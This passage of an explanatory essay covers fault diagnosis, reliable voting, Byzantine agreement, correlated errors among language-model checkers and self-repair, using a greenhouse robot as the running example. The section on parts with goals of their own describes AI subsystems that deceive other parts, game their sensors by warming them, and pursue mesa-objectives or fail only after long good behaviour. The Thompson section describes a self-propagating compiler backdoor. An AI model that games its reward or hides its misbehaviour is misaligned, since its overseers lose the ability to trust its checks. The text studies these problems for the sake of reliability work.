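Each pattern of results fits at most one row of the table. For example, if A passes B, B passes C and C fails A, only A can be faulty. If B were faulty, A would have failed it, and if C were faulty, B would have failed it. The only pattern missing from the table is three fails, which requires at least two faulty units.

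The guarantee holds only if at most t units are faulty, and the test results don't always show when more are. Suppose A and B are both faulty. C correctly fails A, but A may pass B, and B may fail C. This pattern is in the bottom row of the table, so the system will replace C, its only healthy unit. If all three units are faulty, they may all pass one another.

The two conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Suppose A and B test each other, A also tests C, and C tests nothing. There are three units, and each has at least one tester. But if A and B fail each other and A passes C, either A or B could be faulty, and C provides no test result to settle which. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proved that the conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. It also gave complete conditions for systems where some do.

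For larger values of t, Preparata and colleagues arrange 2t + 1 units in a ring and have each unit test the next t. Identifying two faults then takes five units and ten tests, and identifying three takes seven units and 21 tests. An agent that can repair one part at a time needs fewer tests, because it only has to find one faulty unit, replace it and start again. If five units each test only the next one, the agent can't always identify two faulty units at once, but it can always identify at least one if any unit is faulty.

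In the most common patterns, two passes in a row come just before a fail somewhere in this ring, so that A passes B, B passes C, and C fails D. If C were faulty, B would have to be faulty for passing it, and A would have to be faulty for passing B. That would make three faults, which is more than the limit of two. C is therefore healthy, so D is faulty.

The greenhouse robot also has seven parts, but it falls far short of the seven-unit design. A temperature sensor can't test a planner, for example. More importantly, no part tests the checker, which tests every change to the other parts. By the second condition, the robot can't be sure of diagnosing even a single fault, because a faulty checker could produce the same results as a healthy one.

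Real tests are also less reliable than the model assumes. A defective chip can pass nearly every short test, as the earlier example of Google's servers showed. Suppose A is the only faulty unit in the ring of three and C wrongly passes it. If A then reports that B is faulty, the pattern of results points to B, which is healthy. The theorems also don't specify which part collects the results and draws the conclusion, and if that part is faulty, it can identify any unit as the failed one.

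### Faults in memory

An agent has to store its test results, and its memory can change them. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) examines this problem in idealised agents whose memories can be altered by the environment.

Such a change matters because ordinary AIXI treats its recorded history as certain. If one past temperature in its memory changes from 22 to 54, AIXI drops the program that describes the real greenhouse. A slightly longer program, which follows the same laws but makes an exception for that minute, still fits the record. AIXI may therefore go on predicting well, but it will attribute the odd reading to the greenhouse and never to its own memory. If a faulty memory cell keeps altering the record in a regular way, AIXI will learn a false law of nature.

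An agent that can be damaged needs hypotheses about how its memory might change. It can then treat its memories as evidence about the past, just as a line of code is evidence about a programmer's intentions. These hypotheses must be fairly specific. In Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation, a programmer suggests that an AI could always allow for the possibility that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories. The AI replies that this makes only a small difference. Doubting everything equally gives it no reason to think the error is where the programmer wants it to look.

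An agent can compare the probabilities of specific explanations for the conflict between its target of 54 degrees and the 22 degrees in its self-description. Suppose the probability of a bit flip that turns 22 into 54 is one in ten million, and the probability that the owner recently changed the target to 54 without updating the self-description is one in ten thousand. Before the agent considers other evidence, the owner's change is a thousand times as likely as the bit flip to be responsible.

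The robot then looks in its log and finds no record of a change by the owner. What it should conclude depends on how often the log loses an entry:

- If the log loses one entry in ten thousand, the probability of an unrecorded change by the owner is one in a hundred million. A bit flip is now ten times as likely.
- If the log loses one entry in a hundred, the probability of an unrecorded change is one in a million. The owner is still ten times as likely to be responsible.

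The robot will make opposite repairs in response to the same empty log, depending on how reliable it believes its memory to be. It may have based that belief on records of past incidents, which are stored in the same memory.

A checksum avoids much of this difficulty. It is a short number that software calculates from a record and stores beside the record. When the owner changes the target, the software updates the checksum. If a cosmic ray changes the target, the checksum stays the same and no longer matches. Even if an accident scrambles the whole record, it has only about one chance in 65,536 of matching a good 16-bit checksum. But a checksum doesn't protect against a faulty editor that writes the wrong temperature, because the editor will also calculate a matching checksum for it.

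### When the repair tool carries the fault

If the editor is faulty, rebuilding it from its original design does not always fix it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into machine code that computers can run. A compiler has source code too, and programmers usually produce a new version by running that code through the existing compiler.

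Thompson began with a harmless case. In the programming language C, `\v` stands for a control character whose code number is 11, so a C compiler has to contain that number. A programmer can write 11 in the compiler's source code, compile it once, and then replace the 11 with `\v`. After that, the number is no longer in the source code, and each new compiler gets it from the one that compiled it.

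Suppose the programmer had typed 12 by mistake. Every later compiler would contain the error, although its source code would look correct. No one could find the fault by reading the source code or remove it by compiling that code again.

Thompson then showed that someone could do this deliberately by altering a compiler. The altered compiler adds a hidden flaw whenever it translates a particular program. When it translates a clean copy of its own source code, it adds the alteration to the new compiler. The alteration therefore persists even after the attacker deletes every trace of it from the source code.

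This is a serious exception to the earlier point that an intact description gives the offspring of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine a working replacement for a broken part. That is true only if the constructor follows the description faithfully. If the greenhouse robot's editor adds the same error to every editor it writes, neither a perfect set of plans nor old plans restored from a backup will fix the error, because the faulty editor would still build the new one.

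David A. Wheeler proposed a reply called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler to check the suspect one:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the compiler that results to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output of step 2, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

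The compiler from step 1 will usually have different machine code from the suspect one, because different compilers translate the same instructions differently. But if everything is in order, both came from the same source code and do the same job, so they should produce identical output when they translate that source code in step 2. The method requires the suspect compiler to reproduce its own machine code exactly when it translates its own source code. If the suspect compiler has a hidden alteration that isn't in its source code, the comparison will reveal a difference.

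The second compiler can be slow and have faults of its own, as long as it translates this one piece of source code correctly. But the method depends on the two compilers being independent. If both contain the same hidden alteration, perhaps because someone built one with the other, their outputs may match and the alteration will go unnoticed. Using an old compiler from an unrelated group of programmers makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The same concern applies when a coding agent rewrites itself and one model both writes and reviews the change.

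A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but not that the source code is right, so a design error passes the test. A mismatch is less informative because either compiler could be at fault, just as either of two units could be when each reports the other as faulty. A third, independent compiler would identify the faulty one if at most one of the three is faulty.

The greenhouse robot could check its editor in this way if it had a second editor from a different designer, and if both always produced the same output from the same plans. A planner that learnt its behaviour from data would be harder to check. No source code fully determines such a planner, and repeating the training often gives slightly different numbers even when nothing is wrong. A bit-by-bit comparison would raise a false alarm whenever this happened.

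## How can unreliable parts make a reliable agent?

If at most one of three compilers is faulty, the other two can outvote it. An agent could apply this idea to all its parts by keeping three copies of each and acting on the majority answer. But some part has to count the votes, and that part can fail too.

### Von Neumann's majority vote

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out when voting helps even if the voter is as unreliable as the other parts. The paper began as lectures and was published in 1956. He modelled machines made of simple switching parts, each of which independently gives the wrong output with probability e whenever it operates.

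If nothing controls the errors, they accumulate even when e is small. Suppose a part stores one bit by feeding its output back into itself, and each cycle flips the bit with probability e = 1%. The probability that the bit is right after s cycles is 1/2 + (1 − 2e)^s/2. After 100 cycles that is about 57%, little better than chance.

Now suppose three copies of a part feed a voter, and each copy is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is M = 3p² − 2p³. The voter's output is wrong if it correctly reports a wrong majority or misreports a right one:

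p′ = (1 − e)M + e(1 − M) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If e is 1% and the copies are wrong 10% of the time, the voter is wrong 3.7% of the time. Three separate groups like this one can feed another voter, which is wrong 1.4% of the time. A third round of voting lowers the error to 1.06%, and with more rounds it settles near 1.03%.

Voting only works if e is below 1/6. To see why, let d be how far p is below 1/2, the point at which an answer is worthless. Substituting p = 1/2 − d into the formula gives the new distance:

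d′ = (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³)

When d is small, the vote multiplies it by about 1.5 and the voter's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2e. The answer moves away from a coin toss only if 1.5(1 − 2e) is greater than 1, so e must be less than 1/6. With a worse voter, every round brings the answer closer to a coin toss, however good the copies were at the start.

For e below 1/6, the error settles where d′ = d, which is roughly e + 3e² when e is small. At e = 1%, this is about 1.03%, and almost all of it comes from the last voter's own failure rate. Adding copies can't reduce that part of the error, because the answer still has to pass through one final voter.

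The limit for a complete machine is stricter because voting cancels errors only among copies of the same answer, and a circuit also has to combine different signals, which adds their errors. Von Neumann's full construction needs parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, or only 0.41% of the time to keep the final error at 2%.

Voting also requires many parts, because each vote needs three copies of whatever came before it. The number of parts therefore roughly triples with each step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

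His other method, multiplexing, needs fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a pulse and 0 if at most 7% do. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and recombines them in small groups, which pushes a bundle that has drifted to 90% back towards 100%. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three out of ten billion. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors, each bundle would need about 14,000 wires. Von Neumann considered this impractical for the machines of his time, but not for nerve cells.

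A bundle has no single last wire, so the error inside the machine can fall below e. But e is again the minimum error wherever a bundle has to drive one physical device, such as the only vent motor in a greenhouse.

### Outvoting a broken part does not repair it

In von Neumann's model, parts work normally again after an error. If a part breaks permanently instead, its output still counts in the majority vote. When p is the probability that a copy has broken, the probability of a wrong majority is still 3p² − 2p³, so three copies do worse than one once p exceeds 1/2.

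Suppose each of three temperature sensors has a 10% chance of breaking in any year, and the voter is perfect. After seven years, the probability that a given sensor has broken is 52%, and the probability that at least two have is 53%, so three sensors are no more reliable than one over that period. If the greenhouse robot instead replaces any broken sensor at the end of each month, the probability that it ever loses its majority of working sensors in those seven years is about 2%.

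This assumes that the part that makes the replacements never fails. If that part can fail, the agent needs a form of repair that works without any one part controlling it.

### Self-stabilisation

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a form of repair in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). A system is self-stabilising if it reaches a correct state from any starting state and then stays correct until another fault occurs. In his systems, each part receives information only from its neighbours, and no part oversees the rest.

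One of his examples is a ring of machines that take turns. Suppose three controllers, A, B and C, share the greenhouse's vent motor, and only one should use it at a time. Each stores a number, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and follows a simple rule:

- A has the turn if its number equals C's. To end its turn, it adds 1 to its number, going back to 0 after 2.
- B has the turn if its number differs from A's. To end its turn, it copies A's number.
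- C has the turn if its number differs from B's. To end its turn, it copies B's number.

If all three numbers are 0, only A has the turn. When A changes its number to 1, the turn passes to B, then to C, and then back to A.

Suppose a fault changes the numbers to 1, 0 and 1. All three controllers then have the turn at once. If A finishes first, the numbers become 2, 0 and 1, and only B and C have the turn. If B finishes next, they become 2, 2 and 1, and only C has it. From then on the controllers take turns properly again. Dijkstra proved that the ring recovers from every starting state, whatever order the controllers act in, provided each number can take enough different values for the size of the ring.

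No controller detects the fault, and none can tell when the recovery is complete. Until then, the motor may receive conflicting commands.

The guarantee covers damage to the numbers but not to the rules. For example, a fault could make A copy C's number whenever the two differ, just as B and C copy their neighbours' numbers. The ring would then stop as soon as all three numbers matched, and no controller would ever have the turn again.

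The ring also returns to some correct state, which may not be the one it was in before. That is fine for taking turns, since it doesn't matter who goes first, but not for storing a goal. If a fault changes the target temperature from 22 degrees to 54, no rule can recover the 22 unless some other part of the system still stores it.

### Repair under constant noise

Dijkstra's ring can recover only if faults stop for long enough, whereas Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001) deals with systems in which they never stop. A cellular automaton is an array of identical cells. Each cell has a state, such as 0 or 1, and repeatedly updates it by applying a fixed rule to its own state and those of its neighbours. In Gács's version, every update has a small chance of going wrong.

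Storing even a single bit is hard for a row of such cells. Suppose every cell starts at 0, and the row should stay mostly 0. If each cell takes the majority state of its neighbourhood, the row corrects isolated errors. But noise eventually produces a long block of 1s. A cell at the edge of the block has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby shows which side is wrong.

Gács solves this by organising the cells into blocks called colonies. Each colony behaves like one larger cell in a second automaton, whose cells form colonies that behave like the cells of a third, and so on. Roughly speaking, a larger cell is damaged only if two separate bursts of damage hit its colony close together. Damage with probability ε at one level therefore has probability of about ε² at the next. For example, a probability of one in a thousand falls to about one in a million at the next level and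 one in a trillion at the level after that.

The colonies' boundaries exist only in the states of their cells, which the noise also corrupts, so the cells have to keep rebuilding the structure that corrects their errors. Fragments of broken colonies erase themselves, and neighbouring colonies grow into the gap.

Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) say in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* that very few people have simulated this automaton because it is so large and complicated. The stability result covers only noise below some small level, although they describe the automaton as stable against any amount of noise. Also, only an infinite row can keep its bit forever.

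A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a harder task because it has only one active part, a head that moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. If every symbol on the tape could decay at any moment, one head could never repair them fast enough. Çapuni and Gács therefore assume that faults affect only what the head does. Their first machine, in *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults* (2012), survives short bursts of faults if there is enough time between them. The machine in *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) can complete arbitrarily long computations despite faults at random times, if the faults are rare enough.

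In the later machine, a colony of tape cells represents each symbol of the computation. The head carries out the main work of each step three times and changes the stored symbol only after a majority vote. Each cell also records its position in the colony and how far the work has progressed. The head often doubles back to compare these records and starts a repair if they are inconsistent. After a large burst of faults, the lowest level rebuilds only the colonies' structure. Higher levels recover the lost information, which they store redundantly.

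Çapuni and Gács prove that the slowdown grows more slowly than any power of the computation's length. The probability of a wrong final answer is at most a constant multiple of the fault rate. It can't be reduced below that order because the answer ends up in a single tape cell.

These constructions rebuild almost everything, but not the rule that directs the rebuilding. Gács assumes that a fault changes a cell's state and leaves its rule intact. Çapuni and Gács use the method behind Kleene's recursion theorem to make every level run the same program, then build this program into the machine's basic rule, which faults can't change. Both constructions also assume that no damage is permanent. The greenhouse robot's editor is a program stored in ordinary memory, so neither assumption holds for it.

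### Byzantine faults

A faulty part can send "open" to one part and "shut" to another, which is worse than making random errors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) compares such parts to traitors among generals who must agree on whether to attack.

Suppose controller A reads the greenhouse's temperature and sends an order to controllers B and C, which each operate one vent. Healthy controllers must all carry out the same order, and if A is healthy, that order must be A's. B and C can tell each other what they received.

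Suppose B receives "open" from A, and C reports that it received "shut".

- If C is faulty and A is healthy, B must open its vent.
- If A is faulty and sent two different orders, C's report is accurate. B has exactly the same messages as in the other case, so it opens its vent. C has received "shut" from A and a report of "open" from B, so by the same reasoning it shuts its vent.

The healthy controllers then do opposite things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that no longer exchange of messages between three parts can solve this.

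A fourth controller, D, solves it. B, C and D compare the orders they received, and each follows the majority. If A is healthy and D is faulty, B has A's order and C's accurate report of it, which together outvote D's report. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all healthy and have the same three orders, so they reach the same result.

In general, tolerating t faulty parts takes at least 3t + 1 parts, so tolerating two takes seven. Systems of units that test one another need only 2t + 1, but this assumes that something reliable collects all the test results. The Byzantine bound of 3t + 1 also no longer applies if parts can put unforgeable signatures on their messages, because C then couldn't misreport A's order.

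The theorem guarantees that the controllers will agree, but not that they will be right. If A passes on readings from a sensor that is five degrees low, all the controllers will agree on the wrong action.

### Parts with goals of their own

The Byzantine bound holds even if the faulty parts cooperate cleverly, as long as no more than t parts are faulty. That limit is hard to guarantee if a part pursues its own goal and can influence the others. Demski and Garrabrant call the task of preventing such conflicts subsystem alignment.

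MIRI's online version of their work describes an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may do better by its own measure by deceiving the first. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs that stay safe even when some parts become far more capable than others. In the greenhouse, a planner that tries to maximise good temperature readings might learn to warm the sensor instead of the air. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would not help if the planner could warm all three.

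An agent may create parts whose goals differ from its own because it has to divide up its work. A part whose only goal is to build stairs may build them where the house doesn't need any. Giving every part the agent's whole goal would avoid this, but each part would then have to solve the whole problem. Parts with different goals can also arise by accident, when the agent searches for a good program and finds one that pursues a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its goal must have produced good results in the tests used in the search, but it may produce bad ones elsewhere.

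Testing alone can't rule out that a part will work for a long time and then fail. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever output 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. To be certain that an unknown program of length L is safe, a tester would have to watch it for as long as the longest delay before a first 0 among all programs of that length, and this delay grows faster than any computable function of L. The argument assumes that the tester can't understand the program's code and wants certainty, but it shows that a clean record proves little about a part that could fail later.

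Voting between copies would not help here either, since three copies of the same program would all output 0 at the same moment.

### Common-cause faults

A common-cause fault makes several parts fail together. Suppose each of the greenhouse's three sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's errors instead come from a shared power supply that disturbs all three at once, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often. With a hundred sensors on the same supply, the majority would still be wrong at least 0.1% of the time.

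Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, but wrote that it would be more realistic to let failures depend on each other and on the state of the whole network. Separate power supplies can make hardware failures more independent. Design errors are harder to make independent because every copy contains them. Engineers have therefore tried having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote, a method called N-version programming.

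Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. On a million further tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from the same difficult parts of the geometry.

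Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the study as a test of one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. Rejecting that hypothesis means an engineer can't multiply the failure rates of two programs to get the rate at which both fail, though N-version programming may still be useful.

Very small joint failure rates are also impractical to measure directly. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours, and checking that would take more than a million years of testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level, and that arguments for it are too weak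 to replace experiments.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. It used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was a single mistake, which appeared in all three languages. The task calls for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

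Ron and colleagues then let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, and the worst failed 419 times. Voting almost eliminated the mistakes that only one program made, but it did not remove the mistake that many of them shared.

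### Shared errors among language models

An agent built from language models might use several different ones to check each other's work. Separate companies train these models on largely the same kinds of text, and the models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

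Correlated errors sharply reduce the value of a large panel. If k models have an average correlation r between their errors, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their nine votes were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as right, so some of the shared errors may reflect debatable questions. But the panel's votes were worth just as little when the task was choosing the better of two responses.

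A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), compared with 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a problem that they all get wrong. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on so few problems.

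Using more varied models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of that gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

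The most important number for an agent's checkers is how often they all approve the same bad change. If two checkers each approve a bad change with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is r, both approve it with probability p² + rp(1 − p). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general form of this formula. If p is 10% and r is 0.3, both checkers approve 3.7% of bad changes, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Reducing r to 0.2 lowers the 3.7% to 2.8%, while halving p instead lowers it to 1.7%.

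Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models with publicly available weights. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's judgements from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than a less similar one.

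They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Two checkers each judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. The greenhouse robot could test its checkers with the claims that a change to its planner is safe at night and that it is unsafe at night. But if both checkers learnt only from daytime records, they may both accept that a deadly change is safe and reject that it is unsafe. The test would miss this error because their answers would be consistent.

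## Does self-repair need a self-model?

The greenhouse robot used a self-model to suspect its drifting sensor, test it and correct the readings. Dijkstra's ring of controllers recovered from scrambled numbers without any self-model, and no controller detected the fault. Some kinds of recovery therefore work without a self-model, but according to a well-known argument, any good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

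### The good regulator theorem

The argument comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady by responding to disturbances, as the greenhouse robot does with the temperature.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and increases as the outcomes become more varied.

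Suppose the robot sometimes opens the vent on sunny days, which gives 22 degrees, and sometimes leaves it shut, which gives 30. Across all weather, the greenhouse is at 22 degrees 60% of the time and 30 degrees 40% of the time, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.97 bits. If the robot opened the vent more often in the sun and the split became 70% and 30%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never lets one state lead to two outcomes.

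Such a regulator might still alternate between two responses that have the same outcome, such as opening the vent and running a fan. Conant and Ashby set these regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators always respond to the same state in the same way, so they are models of the system in the sense that the system's state determines theirs.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's original theorem covers only some good regulators, not every one as its title claims. The model it guarantees can be as simple as a table that lists one response for each kind of weather. And because the theorem tests only whether the outcome is predictable, a greenhouse robot that reliably froze the tomatoes would count as a perfect regulator.

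Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that can't fully observe their surroundings. For example, a simple thermostat has two states, heater on and heater off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 23 degrees, turns it on at 21, and changes nothing at 22. If it starts with the heater on at 21 degrees, the temperature stays between 21 and 23 forever.

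An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. While the heater is on, the temperature is always 21 or 22 at the start of a step, so the observer can treat "on" as the belief that it is 21 or 22. Likewise, "off" is the belief that it is 22 or 23. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that it was 21 or 22, ran the heater for a step and then read 23 would stop believing that. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a deterministic agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about the environment that justify its actions.

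The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They conclude that their theorem gives designers no reason to start by building a model, whereas Conant and Ashby interpreted their own theorem as giving one.

It also doesn't establish that an agent needs a self-model, because the beliefs are about the agent's environment even if the agent is regulating its own internal state. An observer could instead treat the robot's editor as the agent and the rest of the robot as the environment. An editor that kept those other parts working would then have a model of them, but perhaps only a trivial one. For example, an editor that constantly reinstalled the planner from a backup, whatever the planner was doing, would be like the doorstop.

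### Robots that model their own bodies

Experiments with damaged robots give stronger support for self-models. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. It could sense the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body, but it didn't start with a description of how its parts were connected. It worked this out in a repeated cycle:

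1. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program looks for possible body plans that would explain all the recordings so far.
3. The robot simulates many movements on these candidate bodies and chooses the one for which their predictions differ most.

The third step follows the same principle as de Kleer and Williams's method for choosing which wire to measure in a faulty circuit. Movements chosen this way led to the correct body plan more often than random movements did. After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to work out a gait in simulation, then walked that way in reality. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot resumed the cycle, revised its model to include a shorter leg, and worked out a new gait.

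Lipson's group has since replaced the tilt sensors with a camera. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns from a short video of its own movements to predict where its body will be for any setting of its joints. The arm can use these predictions to plan movements, detect changes to its body, and adapt its model to damage.

A person can also tell a robot what is damaged. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) presents a model that predicts a vehicle's motion from its recent movements and a written description of what is broken. The robot doesn't have to diagnose the damage itself, but the method depends on someone else diagnosing it correctly.

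A self-model can match the robot's observations closely and still be wrong about how the robot moves. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in the positions and directions of the joints' axes. The first model's axes were learnt from images, and the second's from measurements of the position of the arm's tip. The models reproduced pictures of the arm almost equally well, and which one scored higher depended on whether the background was white or black. But the first model's predictions of the tip's position were wrong by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the second.

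The robot couldn't have discovered this by checking its plans against its own model. With either model, the planning software found joint settings that should have brought the tip within about 0.03 mm of its target. When the arm carried out the plans, it missed by 7.6 mm with the first model and 2.3 mm with the second. Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model used for control needs checking against an independent measurement of where the robot goes. In the greenhouse, the ice bath provided the independent check on the sensor.

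### Recovery without diagnosis

*Robots That Can Adapt like Animals* (Cully et al., 2015) showed that a walking robot can recover from damage without working out what is broken. The six-legged robot carried a map of about 13,000 gaits, which a search program had produced in advance by simulating an undamaged robot. The program sorted gaits by how much each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest it found of each kind.

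After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. If the gait fails, the robot lowers its predictions for similar gaits, so it next tries something quite different. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any other gait. In the experiments, the robot never had to find out which leg was damaged, and it usually found a good gait in less than two minutes, even with a broken or missing leg.

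The map still depends on a model of the robot's body. The designers used this model before the damage, and the robot stored only the results. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) similarly points out that methods of this kind often rely on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the intact one. Methods that build a new self-model can handle much larger changes. If the greenhouse robot lost all its wheels and had to drag itself by its arm, a map of ways to drive would be no use.

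Neither Bongard's robot nor Cully's repairs its leg. Both change the part that controls the legs to suit the body they now have.

Neural cellular automata rebuild parts they have lost. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained grids of simulated cells to grow into pictures such as a lizard. Each cell stores 16 numbers, four of which give its colour and transparency. It updates them with a small neural network whose only inputs are the states of that cell and its neighbours. Every cell uses the same network, and no cell contains the whole picture.

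Cells trained only to grow the lizard often let it decay or spread when they ran for longer than in training, so the researchers also trained them to keep a finished lizard stable, and then to regrow pieces that had been cut out. After that, the cells could replace a missing tail or even half the body.

The damage erases the cells' states but leaves the network intact, much like the faults in Gács's automaton. The cells also have only one design to return to. If the training picture had shown a lizard with five legs, the cells would regrow the fifth leg every time someone cut it off.

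### Compensation inside language models

Language models seem to be a more surprising case of recovery without diagnosis, since nobody designed them to recover from damage. A language model has many layers, each of which adds to the values in a shared list of numbers, and the final values determine the next word. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with seven billion parameters completed factual statements. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced for an unrelated prompt.

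Disabling an attention layer, which carries information between words, often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the right answer, making up for part of the loss. For example, layer 20 partly compensated for the loss of layer 18. Some other late layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. Dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them, can't explain these changes because the model was trained without it.

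In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation in several model families. It was only partial and varied a lot between prompts, and they thought it unlikely to have a single cause. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) have since argued that it does mostly have a single cause, and that the model isn't responding to damage at all.

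Their explanation is that some components oppose an earlier signal all the time. Deleting the signal also ends the opposition, which looks like help. They describe a later component's contribution to the right answer by a straight line:

contribution = a + gλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 if the signal is gone, and −1 if it is reversed. Each component has a fixed a and g. If a is 1 and g is −3, the component normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the right answer. If a researcher deletes the signal, λ becomes 0 and the component contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to have changed its behavior to compensate for the deletion.

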